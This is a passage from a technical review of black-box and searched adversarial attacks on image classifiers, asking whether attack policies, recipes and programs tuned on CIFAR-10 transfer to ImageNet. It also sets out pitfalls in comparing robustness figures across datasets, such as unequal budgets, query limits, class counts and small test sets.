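Yin and colleagues also reran MetaAttack, an older method in which a network learns to predict gradients. Its targeted success rate was 99% to 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 10% to 34% on ImageNet. The learned component may not be the cause of this drop, because NES, which involves no training, also fell, from 92–100% to 33–79%. Square Attack stayed at 99% or above on both datasets.

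Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, avoid the transfer problem by training a new agent for every image. Their attack, RIBA, learns an average and a spread for each value of the perturbation, along with a small network that predicts how well a perturbation will work. Once the attack succeeds, RIBA discards everything it has learned and keeps only its settings, which the team tuned on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

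On ImageNet, RIBA still learns a 32×32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image. The number of values to learn stays at 3,072, so the tuned settings are used on a search of the same size as before. However, RIBA cannot use any pattern finer than the enlargement allows. For Inception v3, repeating the perturbation to fill 64×64 before enlarging it worked better, and this was the only setting the team changed.

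| Queries per successful attack | Square Attack, median | RIBA, median | Square Attack, mean | RIBA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 67 | 50 | 147 | 107 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 31 | 66 | 221 | 239 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 102 | 79 | 204 | 311 |

RIBA is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, but the results on ImageNet are mixed. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's lead on Inception v3 to its opening stripes, which suit convolutional networks. However, RIBA won on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which is also convolutional. The loss of fine detail or the settings carried over from CIFAR-10 may also have hurt RIBA's results on ImageNet, and tuning RIBA on ImageNet would help to show which.

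A learned attack can also be made independent of image size by applying one small network to each pixel value separately. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) does this for white-box attacks. The network takes the gradient for a value and, using a memory of earlier steps, outputs a change to that value. The team trained it on several defences at once, repeatedly holding some out, so that it would work on unfamiliar ones. Combined with a better choice of starting points, it left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 12 defended models they studied, which is evidence of transfer between defences. Changing the resolution would add a difficulty, because Simon-Gabriel's theory predicts that typical gradient entries are seven times smaller on ImageNet. Unless the attack rescales them, the network's inputs would fall outside the range it was trained on.

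### How to test whether a policy transfers

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of policy trained on ImageNet. Without that comparison, a good result shows that the small-image policy is useful on large images, but not how much better a native one would be. A convincing test would work as follows:

- Train the policy on CIFAR-10 and freeze it, with no further learning on ImageNet.
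- Train a second policy in the same way on ImageNet, with the same number of images and several random starts.
- Run both against a random policy, the best single action and a hand-made schedule chosen on separate ImageNet images.
- Give every attack the same test images, starting points and query limit, and count any queries that training spent on the target model.

If A stands for robust accuracy, the share of the possible gain that survives the move is

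(A with hand-made schedule − A with transferred policy) / (A with hand-made schedule − A with ImageNet policy)

For the robust ResNet-50 at 5,000 queries, the results from Yatsura and colleagues give the transferred policy a gain of 48.1 − 45.8 = 2.3 points. If an ImageNet-trained policy reached 45.5%, the transferred one would have kept 88% of that policy's gain. If it reached 40%, the transferred one would have kept 28%.

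Yatsura's team made a comparison of this kind for a change of norm. They ran ℓ2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, using either the size network trained on ℓ∞ attacks or one trained on ℓ2 attacks. After 5,000 queries, the ℓ∞-trained network did about as well as AutoAttack's schedule, while the ℓ2-trained one lowered accuracy by roughly one more percentage point. The transferred policy kept almost none of the gain, even though its inputs and outputs fit the new attack and the images were the same.

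If the frozen policy failed on ImageNet, the cause could be the new pictures, their larger size, or both. To separate these causes, one could run the policy on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which would change only the number of pixels, and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32, which would change only the content and the classes.

The same test would be easy to run on RLGPA because its network already accepts the right inputs. Zhou and colleagues could train the policy on 120 CIFAR-10 images, freeze it, and compare it on ImageNet with a policy trained on 120 ImageNet images. The most important baseline would be always choosing Memory with base groups, which needs no training on either dataset. The learned policy did not clearly beat this baseline on CIFAR-10.

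## Attack recipes and programs found by search on small images

Researchers can search for an attack before running it, by having a computer try many combinations or short programs on small images and keep the best one. Unlike a learned policy, which adjusts an attack while it runs, the result is a fixed procedure, so anyone can check line by line which parts depend on image size.

### Recipes made from existing attacks

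*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searched for recipes, which are ordered lists of known attacks, usually three, each with a maximum size and a number of steps. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced. Between attacks, the program pulls the total change back inside the overall budget, so a long recipe cannot exceed it.

Each recipe had three entries. For ℓ∞ budgets, each entry could be one of six attacks or blank, with eight sizes and eight step counts, which makes about 90 million possible recipes. A genetic algorithm started with 20 random recipes and ran for up to 40 generations, each adding ten new recipes made by mixing and altering good ones, so it tried at most about 420. Recipes scored higher for causing wrong labels and lower for using extra steps. The search used 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and took three days on a GPU.

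The best recipe against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 started with 50 steps of a multi-targeted attack, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It then ran the same attack for 25 more steps, followed by 125 steps of PGD with the margin loss. This left 49.18% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 50.12% for the best single attack and 52.09% for the best of 100 random recipes. AutoAttack left 49.25% but needed six times as many gradient calculations.

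Mao and colleagues then used the CIFAR-10 recipe on other networks and datasets, and ran a new search for each. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target | Image size | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 recipe | Recipe searched on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 42.41% | 42.22% | 42.13% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 50.27% | 49.90% | 49.90% |
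| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 48.12% | 47.67% | 47.61% |
| ResNet-50, SVHN (house numbers) | 32×32 | 56.36% | 55.91% | 55.74% |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 28×28 | 88.61% | 88.32% | 88.24% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 17.84% | 17.59% | 17.54% |

The transferred recipe beat AutoAttack every time and came within 0.2 points of the one found by a dedicated search. The table is evidence that recipes transfer between image subjects and networks, but it doesn't test transfer between resolutions because all its datasets have tiny images.

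A separate experiment used ImageNet, with 1,000 images for the new search and 1,000 for testing.

| Defence on ImageNet | Budget | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 recipe | ImageNet recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |
| Feature denoising | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 21.54% | 19.41% | 19.27% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ2, 3 | 36.3% | 35.18% | 35.07% |
| Free adversarial training | ℓ2, 3 | 34.11% | 33.95% | 33.89% |

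The recipe found on CIFAR-10 kept 73% to 95% of the gain over AutoAttack that a new search on ImageNet achieved. It transferred about as well to SVHN, MNIST and CIFAR-100, where it kept 73% to 83%. The differences between the last two columns are about one test image in a thousand, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the three-day search on CIFAR-10 apparently did not need repeating for ImageNet.

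The recipes below, which the search found on each dataset, help to explain why. Sizes are rewritten as shares of the budget.

| Norm and stage | Found on CIFAR-10 | Found on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, stage 1 | multi-targeted, full budget, 50 steps | multi-targeted, full budget, 100 steps |
| ℓ∞, stage 2 | multi-targeted, full budget, 25 steps | multi-targeted, full budget, 50 steps |
| ℓ∞, stage 3 | PGD with margin loss, full budget, 125 steps | ordinary PGD, three quarters of budget, 150 steps |
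| ℓ2, stage 1 | multi-targeted, full budget, 100 steps | multi-targeted, full budget, 100 steps |
| ℓ2, stage 2 | PGD, seven eighths of budget, 125 steps | PGD, seven eighths of budget, 125 steps |
| ℓ2, stage 3 | DDN, 1,000 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |

The DDN attack shrinks its change to an image when the image fools the model and enlarges it when it does not. The two ℓ2 recipes differ only in budget. If the team rescaled the CIFAR-10 sizes in this way for the ImageNet tests, the gaps of 0.06 and 0.11 points between the two ℓ2 results are variation between runs of one recipe. The ℓ∞ gaps of 0.09 and 0.14 points are hardly larger, even though the ℓ∞ recipe for ImageNet used 300 steps instead of 200.

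This works only if the sizes are expressed as fractions of the budget. An ℓ2 size of 0.5 is the whole budget on CIFAR-10 but a sixth of the ImageNet budget of 3. The team also replaced the fixed step sizes in the recipe's attacks with adaptive ones like Auto-PGD's, so users don't have to set them. As a result, the recipe contained few numbers that could be wrong for a new resolution.

Mao's team warn that recipes may not transfer between defences. This seems a more serious risk than a change in image size, because a recipe can work only if at least one of its attacks suits the defence.

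### Programs assembled at random

In 2022, Fu, Dong and colleagues, in *AutoDA*, searched for new attack programs instead of lists of known ones. Their attacks are decision-based, so they receive only the model's label. Every candidate runs inside the same hand-written template, a random walk taken from an earlier method called the Boundary attack:

1. Start from an image that the model already misclassifies.
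2. Draw random noise, and use the candidate program to combine it with the current image and the original into a new image.
3. Keep the new image if it is closer to the original and the model still mislabels it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Adjust a step setting s, raising it when recent proposals have often succeeded and lowering it when they have rarely succeeded.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queries run out.

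The search changes only the program in step 2, which it builds from ten basic operations on numbers and vectors, with no loops. Operations such as adding two vectors or measuring a vector's length work the same way on 3,072 values as on 150,528, so a program found on CIFAR-10 runs on ImageNet without code changes.

Fu and colleagues generated about 125 billion random programs in 50 runs. They threw out programs that ignored one of the three inputs (45% of the total) and programs that failed to bring the image closer to the original (another 54%). About 35 million programs (0.028%) passed both checks. The team scored these on a handful of images, against a small network that distinguished only two CIFAR-10 classes. Programs first ran for 100 steps, and the best in each batch then ran for 10,000. The network could label 60,000 images a second, so the search's limit of 25 billion queries would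 take one graphics card about five days.

The two best programs, AutoDA 1st and AutoDA 2nd, have 10 and 13 statements. On four larger CIFAR-10 networks, both were much stronger than the Boundary attack. For about the first 7,000 queries, they also approached the original image faster than the best human-designed attacks, but Sign-OPT, one of those attacks, ended up slightly closer.

### The step setting on ImageNet

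The step setting s is a plain number, and a copied starting value can make the noise in each proposal seven times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The attack can recover from a poor start, because s adapts. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, adopted AutoDA's rule and give it in full. After each proposal, the attack updates a running success rate p and then s:

p ← 0.95p + 0.05k

s ← s · f(p)^0.1

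Here k is 1 if the proposal succeeded and 0 if it failed. The function f rises from 0.5 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.25 and 1.5 at p = 1, so s settles where about a quarter of proposals succeed. If s starts seven times too large and p starts at 0.25, the rule corrects this after about 50 failed proposals in a run of 20,000 queries. A poor starting value of s therefore matters much less than in an attack with a fixed step size.

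Fu and colleagues tested the programs on two ImageNet networks, a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-101, and found that the programs performed about as well as the best human-designed attacks of this kind. They counted an ImageNet attack as successful if the typical change per value was at most about 8/255, or 4/255 in a stricter version. Their CIFAR-10 limits were tighter, at ℓ2 distances of 1 and 0.5, which correspond to 4.6/255 and 2.3/255. Because the limits differ, we can't tell from the success rates whether the programs became weaker on ImageNet. We can compare how they performed relative to other attacks on the same images, and that stayed about the same.

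Fu's team concludes that the human-designed attacks are already close to the best in this search space. This limits what the transfer result can show about automated discovery. People designed the template and the rule for s, and both carried over to ImageNet along with the discovered code.

### Programs written by a language model

Guo and colleagues kept the random-walk template but had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, write the programs. The search ran for 20 generations of ten candidates. In each generation, the model combined pairs of programs or made small changes to single programs. Each program's score was the average ℓ2 distance between the first eight CIFAR-10 test images and their attacked versions after 8,000 queries.

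Write x₀ for the original image, x for the current one, e for the difference x₀ − x, and n for the noise. The final program proposes

x′ = x + s · (e + e/M) + s · (n + s · n/M)

where M is the length of e or n, whichever is greater. This looks more complicated than it is. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 55, much more than e once the attack is under way, so dividing by M makes the extra terms very small. The program essentially moves a fraction s of the way towards the original and adds noise of typical size s to every value.

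In this formula, the noise adds about s²d to the squared distance, and the move towards the original removes about 2s‖e‖². The average proposal therefore gets closer only if s is below about 2‖e‖²/d, which is twice the MSE. If the change per pixel stays the same, the same s works for an image of any size. If the program also multiplied the noise by the current distance ‖e‖, the limit on s would instead be about 2/d, which is 49 times smaller for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Two programs from the same template can thus need different conversions, which have to be derived from each program's algebra.

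Guo's team ran their program only on CIFAR-10, so this prediction is untested on ImageNet. They used 1,000 test images and a ResNet-18, and counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance was below 0.5. HopSkipJump, in the table below, is a human-designed attack that estimates gradients from labels.

| Queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, discovered program | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |
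| Success rate, Boundary attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| Success rate, HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| Mean distance, discovered program | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Mean distance, Boundary attack | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.45 |

At 5,000 queries, the discovered program has the smallest mean distance but almost never succeeds, because nearly all its distances are slightly above the limit of 0.5. Their standard deviation is only 0.14, compared with 0.79 for the Boundary attack. The program seems to approach every image at about the same rate, while the Boundary attack approaches some quickly and others slowly.

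Guo and colleagues describe this as giving up early efficiency for better results after about 8,000 queries. The search measured the distance only at that point, so it did not select for programs that did well at 2,500 queries. Anyone with a smaller query limit would do better with the Boundary attack.

### Newer systems

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) searches for the proportions in which to mix attacks, instead of a sequence of attacks. Ten known attacks each alter the same image, and DASH takes a weighted average of the ten results and the unaltered image. The next stage does the same to that average with its own weights, so three stages need only 33 weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the model's confidence in the correct class while keeping the image similar to the original. DASH measures similarity with SSIM, a score that compares brightness, contrast and structure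 and here has a maximum of 100.

Nafi and colleagues moved the weights between datasets in both directions. The table shows results for an adversarially trained ImageNet network and a robust CIFAR-10 network. Success rates are averages over the plain network and four added defences that clean up the image.

| Weights trained on | Success on ImageNet | SSIM on ImageNet | Success on CIFAR-10 | SSIM on CIFAR-10 |
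|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.65% | 95.40 | 99.61% | 93.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.55% | 95.80 | 99.88% | 93.06 |
| ImageNet | 96.98% | 96.52 | 98.56% | 92.47 |

On ImageNet, attacks using the CIFAR-10 weights succeed more often than those using the ImageNet weights, but they also alter the picture more. On CIFAR-10, attacks using the ImageNet weights succeed less often and alter the picture more than those using the CIFAR-10 weights.

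DASH does not hold the final image to a fixed ℓp budget, so this is an easier test of transfer than the one used for the recipes. One of its ten attacks, an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner, by itself fooled the same ImageNet network on 98.5% of images when no clean-up defence was in place. With a success rate so close to 100%, poorly transferred weights could lower it only slightly. The similarity scores are more informative, and they were about one point worse with the CIFAR-10 weights.

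A language model can also write a new attack for each defence, so the attack doesn't have to transfer. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 75 defended image classifiers and asked for programs that attack them. The agents worked in four steps: run the classifier, make it possible to calculate gradients through it, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that to PGD. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the 51 defences from real research code, broke 11 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

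The agents' failures had little to do with image size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, and could compute gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Carlini and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, twice the usual budget for ImageNet.

*DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations for several kinds of vision model. It produces altered images, not a reusable attack program, so it provides no direct evidence on whether discovered programs transfer.

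### How much a search can overfit

A search that tests many candidates on few images will favour some that were merely lucky. L-AutoDA is the most exposed to this, because it tested about 200 candidates on eight images. Its final program's distance at 10,000 queries had a standard deviation of 0.24 between images, so an average over eight images has a standard error of about 0.08. If each candidate's error were independent, the luckiest of 200 equally good programs would appear better than it was by about 0.23, which is large compared with the final program's actual mean distance of 0.34. The real effect must be much smaller, because all the candidates were tested on the same eight images and an easy set helps all of them.

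There are signs of modest overfitting to the images used in the search. In the search's own test script, the final program's mean distance was 36% lower than the Boundary attack's (0.25 against 0.39). In the full test at 10,000 queries, it was 23% lower. The two tests also used different numbers of queries, so overfitting to the images may explain only part of the change. The program's poor results at 2,500 and 5,000 queries are clearer evidence of overfitting, and they suggest the search fitted the query limit most closely.

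AutoDA tried far more programs, also on a handful of images, yet the best scores from its 50 runs were very similar, with a standard deviation of only 2.4% of the average. This suggests that the runs had reached the limit of what such programs can do, and later tests on larger networks confirmed that the best programs were good. Mao's recipe search was safer still, with a tenth as many candidates as images.

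Across these searches, the structure of the attacks varied less than their raw numerical settings. Every ℓ∞ recipe that Mao's team searched for directly, from MNIST to ImageNet, began with the multi-targeted attack, though its number of steps varied between 50 and 100. AutoDA's code worked on ImageNet without changes, and its step setting can adapt during the attack. Numerical settings transferred well when they were proportions, such as the sizes in the ℓ2 recipes and the weights in DASH.

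There is less evidence about discovered programs than about recipes. Mao's and Nafi's teams both repeated their searches on ImageNet and compared the results, but the AutoDA and L-AutoDA searches used only CIFAR-10. A search on large images might find a program that exploits something small images lack, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. AutoDA's programs could not do this at any resolution, because operations on whole vectors do not depend on which pixels are adjacent.

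## Errors in comparing robustness across datasets

Researchers usually judge whether an attack, setting or budget transfers by comparing robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AutoAttack produces many of these figures, and RobustBench collects them in public rankings. Each figure is fairly reliable on its own, but the difference between a CIFAR-10 figure and an ImageNet figure can be misleading.

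### AutoAttack and the current rankings

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin, aimed at particular wrong classes.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. A defence that spoils the gradients may stop the first three attacks and still fail against Square Attack. FAB seems to contribute the least. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its scores are only about 0.5 points above the official ones.

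*RobustBench* excludes models that don't suit this kind of test, namely those that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the ranking uses the lower figure.

On CIFAR-10, a network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that approximated this operation when computing gradients cut the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench uses the lower figure, so it ranks the network second, behind the one from Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse as the most robust entry. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

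| Leading model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone and is probably a little high, since the adapted attack lowered accuracy by a further 2.2 to 3.1 points on the three CIFAR entries with MeanSparse. A ranking also covers only submitted models, so a stronger ImageNet network may exist.

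### Why scores at 8/255 and 4/255 are not comparable

The leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models have almost the same attack success rate, about 21%, but the ImageNet attacker is allowed to change each pixel value only half as much. The similar rates therefore don't show that robust training now works equally well on both datasets.

Singh and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the robust accuracy of one of their convolutional ImageNet models by 26 points. If the current ImageNet leader, which has 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, lost as many points, it would have about 36% at 8/255, roughly half the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.7%. The CIFAR-10 leader is also ahead at 4/255, where its robust accuracy must be at least 73.7% because a smaller budget cannot lower it.

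Even at equal budgets, the gap would not measure the effect of resolution. The CIFAR-100 leader is 31 points behind the CIFAR-10 leader at the same image size and budget. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and according to RobustBench, its leader was trained on 50 million synthetic images, compared with 300 million for the CIFAR-10 leader.

Averages have the same problem. In Bunzel's count, mean robust accuracy is 53.4% for 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.7% for 30 ImageNet models. Divided by mean clean accuracy, these become 61% and 64%, which makes the ImageNet models look slightly more robust, but the attack budgets differ between the two datasets. These ratios also leave out the clean accuracy lost through robust training. The robust models are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

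The unequal budgets remain in use. *Frame the adversary* (2026) compares attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

### Detecting AutoAttack's changes

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object to the benchmark, arguing that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector catches nearly all of them. They add that detection gets easier as images get larger, so results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to robustness in practical applications.

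One study trained undefended networks of one design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity faces, using the last two at 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Its detector used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each wave pattern in an image. A logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then labeled the image as clean or attacked. The study counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network and escaped the detector.

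The table gives the results for AutoAttack. The last column was calculated from the published F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. This calculation assumes that the test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Images | Escaped logistic regression | Escaped random forest | Clean images the random forest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 8% |
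| ImageNet, 32×32 | 29.3% | 11.0% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 21.3% | 4.3% | 39% |

A stronger version of the detector, which also reads the network's internal features, missed at most 2% in all three cases.

Comparing only escape rates exaggerates the effect of image size here. The random forest missed fewer attacks at 64 pixels than at 32 but raised more false alarms, and it labelled about 78% of the images correctly at both sizes. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. For an attack close to plain PGD, the random forest's F1 score rose from 79 to 84 when the side length doubled, and to 91 when it doubled again. This may be because a larger image gives a detector more values in which to find a change of the same strength. But at 32 pixels, the random forest did far better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so the dataset matters at least as much as the resolution.

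The critique also compares attacks that make changes of very different sizes. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that succeeds, and the random forest's performance against them was close to guessing on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at both image sizes. AutoAttack's component attacks mostly use the whole budget, even on an undefended network that a much smaller change would fool. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests with smaller budgets and report that other attacks still escaped detection more often.

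The main reply is that a detector is part of the defence, so a fair test has to attack it too. *RobustBench* assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, and cites earlier work in which attacks tailored to specific defences broke many that had seemed robust. None of the six attacks in the critique was designed to fool the detector. An attacker could add the detector's score to the loss and look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. A random forest has no useful gradients, but the attacker could use a substitute detector or a random search like Square Attack. DeepFool evaded detection about half the time without being designed to, so evasion may be easy on undefended networks. It could be harder on robust ones, where an attack needs more of its perturbation budget. Without such a test at several image sizes, the detection rates do not show that larger images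 are safer.

### Do attack rankings change between datasets?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks models. It tested 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. Nearly every attack used its default settings on both datasets, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark therefore tests how well default settings transfer between datasets.

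To score an attack on a model, the team plots robust accuracy against the budget and measures the area A under the curve. They build a reference curve, with area A*, from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. If ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, the score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10/255, so ρε₀ is 9 when areas are measured in units of 1/255. If A is 4 and A* is 3.5, an attack scores (9 − 4)/(9 − 3.5), or about 91%.

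The best attacks were mostly the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On both datasets, σ-zero ranked first for ℓ0, DDN for ℓ2, and targeted Auto-PGD for ℓ∞. The top two ℓ1 attacks swapped places, but they were only 0.7 points apart on ImageNet. VFGA, a fast ℓ0 attack, ranked third on both datasets, even though it succeeded on 94% of CIFAR-10 images and only 64% of ImageNet images.

The biggest change came from a default loss function. On CIFAR-10, the original code for untargeted Auto-PGD and a version in the AdvLib library both scored about 97.5% for ℓ∞ perturbations. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version scored 97.0% and the original 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original maximises cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the rescaled margin. Comparing the two on CIFAR-10 alone would not have shown that this choice mattered.

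The agreement between the top-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may be partly a result of the experiment's design. To save time, the team dropped some implementations from the ImageNet tests because they had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so an attack that works well only on large images could not appear in the ImageNet ranking. Testing fewer attacks also makes the reference curve easier to match, which may explain why many ImageNet scores are higher.

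### Budgets in the wrong units or at the wrong size

Before an image reaches many networks, software takes its pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested ImageNet networks that use this step in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The usual ImageNet standard deviations are about 0.225. If an attacker adds the adversarial change after this step but keeps the limit at 8/255, the limit on the original pixel scale is only 8/255 × 0.225 = 1.8/255. A limit of 4/255 becomes 0.9/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. If this happens on only one of two datasets, the model for that dataset will look much more robust than it is.

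An ℓ2 budget in the right units can still distort comparisons between datasets with different resolutions. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a single ℓ2 budget of 7.0 for its main attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. That budget allows a typical change of 32/255 per value at 32×32 but only 4.6/255 at 224×224.

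Resizing creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose a network enlarges CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 before classifying them. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a typical change of 2.3/255 per value if the attacker alters the small image, but 0.33/255 if the attacker alters the enlarged one. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per value either way, but in Fort's experiment the attack was far more effective on the enlarged image.

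Resizing can change a robustness ranking even without an adversarial attack. In 2022, RobustBench removed an unnecessary resizing step from its tests on ImageNet images with common corruptions such as blur, and the top two models swapped places.

### Different classes and different defences

An untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any wrong class, and each image has 999 wrong classes on ImageNet but only nine on CIFAR-10. Suppose an attacker can reach any given wrong class within the perturbation budget on 1% of images, independently of the other classes. An attack on a random target class would succeed 1% of the time on both datasets, but an untargeted attack would succeed on 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 99.9% of ImageNet images. Real classes are not independent, so the true gap is smaller, but a difference in untargeted success may still come largely from the number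 of classes.

Targeted attacks allow a fair comparison across datasets only if the targets are comparable. For an ImageNet picture of a terrier, a random wrong class may be a volcano, while the runner-up class is probably another terrier. A paper that uses random targets on one dataset and runner-up targets on the other compares two different tasks.

Defences make an even larger difference. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes an undefended network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean images to 0.0% under AutoAttack. The attack succeeds on every image that this network labels correctly, compared with 21% of those that the leading model labels correctly at the same budget. If a researcher attacks a defended CIFAR-10 network and an undefended ImageNet one, the attack could appear to improve enormously with resolution even though the difference came from the defence.

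### Query limits and success thresholds that vary by dataset

Papers on black-box attacks often allow more queries for larger images, and sometimes also change the definition of success. RLGPA, the learned attack by Zhou and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter. Its targeted success rates on CIFAR-10 and on an ImageNet ResNet-50 were:

| Share of values the attack may alter | CIFAR-10, 2,000 queries | ImageNet, 10,000 queries | ImageNet, 20,000 queries |
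|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | not listed | not listed |
| 1% | 61% | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5% | not listed | 27.0% | 75.5% |

One of the paper's tables compares a 99% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a 5% threshold with 88.5% on ImageNet at a 1% threshold, which makes ImageNet look harder to attack. At a 1% threshold on both datasets, the rate is higher on ImageNet, at 88.5% compared with 61% on CIFAR-10. If the ImageNet attack is limited to 10,000 queries, the rate is again higher on CIFAR-10.

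The right way to equalise the query limits depends on the purpose of the comparison. The ImageNet limit of 20,000 queries is ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, but it allows one query for every 7.5 image values, compared with one for every 1.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who pays for each query cares about the total number of queries, while a researcher studying how well the search copes with more values may care about the ratio of queries to values.

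The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, RLGPA beat the older SparseEvo by 4 points at the 5% threshold and by 36 points at 1%.

### Tuning on the test images, and using too few of them

If a test uses n independently chosen images and the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 50%, this gives:

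| Test images | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

Zhou's team used 200 ImageNet images and 100 CIFAR-10 images per type of attack. The standard error is 2.3 points for the 88.5% on ImageNet, 4.9 points for the 61% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points for the difference between them. The gap of 27.5 points is far larger than its standard error, but a gap of 8 points could be due to chance.

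Within one dataset, researchers can reduce the uncertainty by using the same images for every model or attack. Reznik's team list AutoAttack accuracies of 62.3% for a Swin-L and 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. If each network had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, as large as the gap. With the shared images, the standard error would be 1.2 points if exactly one of the two networks was correct on 150 of them. Researchers can't do this when comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, because the two datasets have no images in common.

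Tuning an attack on the test images biases its measured success rate upward. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings on 200 images, and each setting has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, the best setting would appear to succeed about 55% of the time. In practice, the bias would be smaller because all ten settings run on the same images, which makes their errors correlated. The bias would also be smaller on a larger test set, so a researcher who tunes on 200 ImageNet images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would overstate the ImageNet success rate more.

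Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake by keeping their default erase ratio instead of switching to the one that looked best on CIFAR-10.

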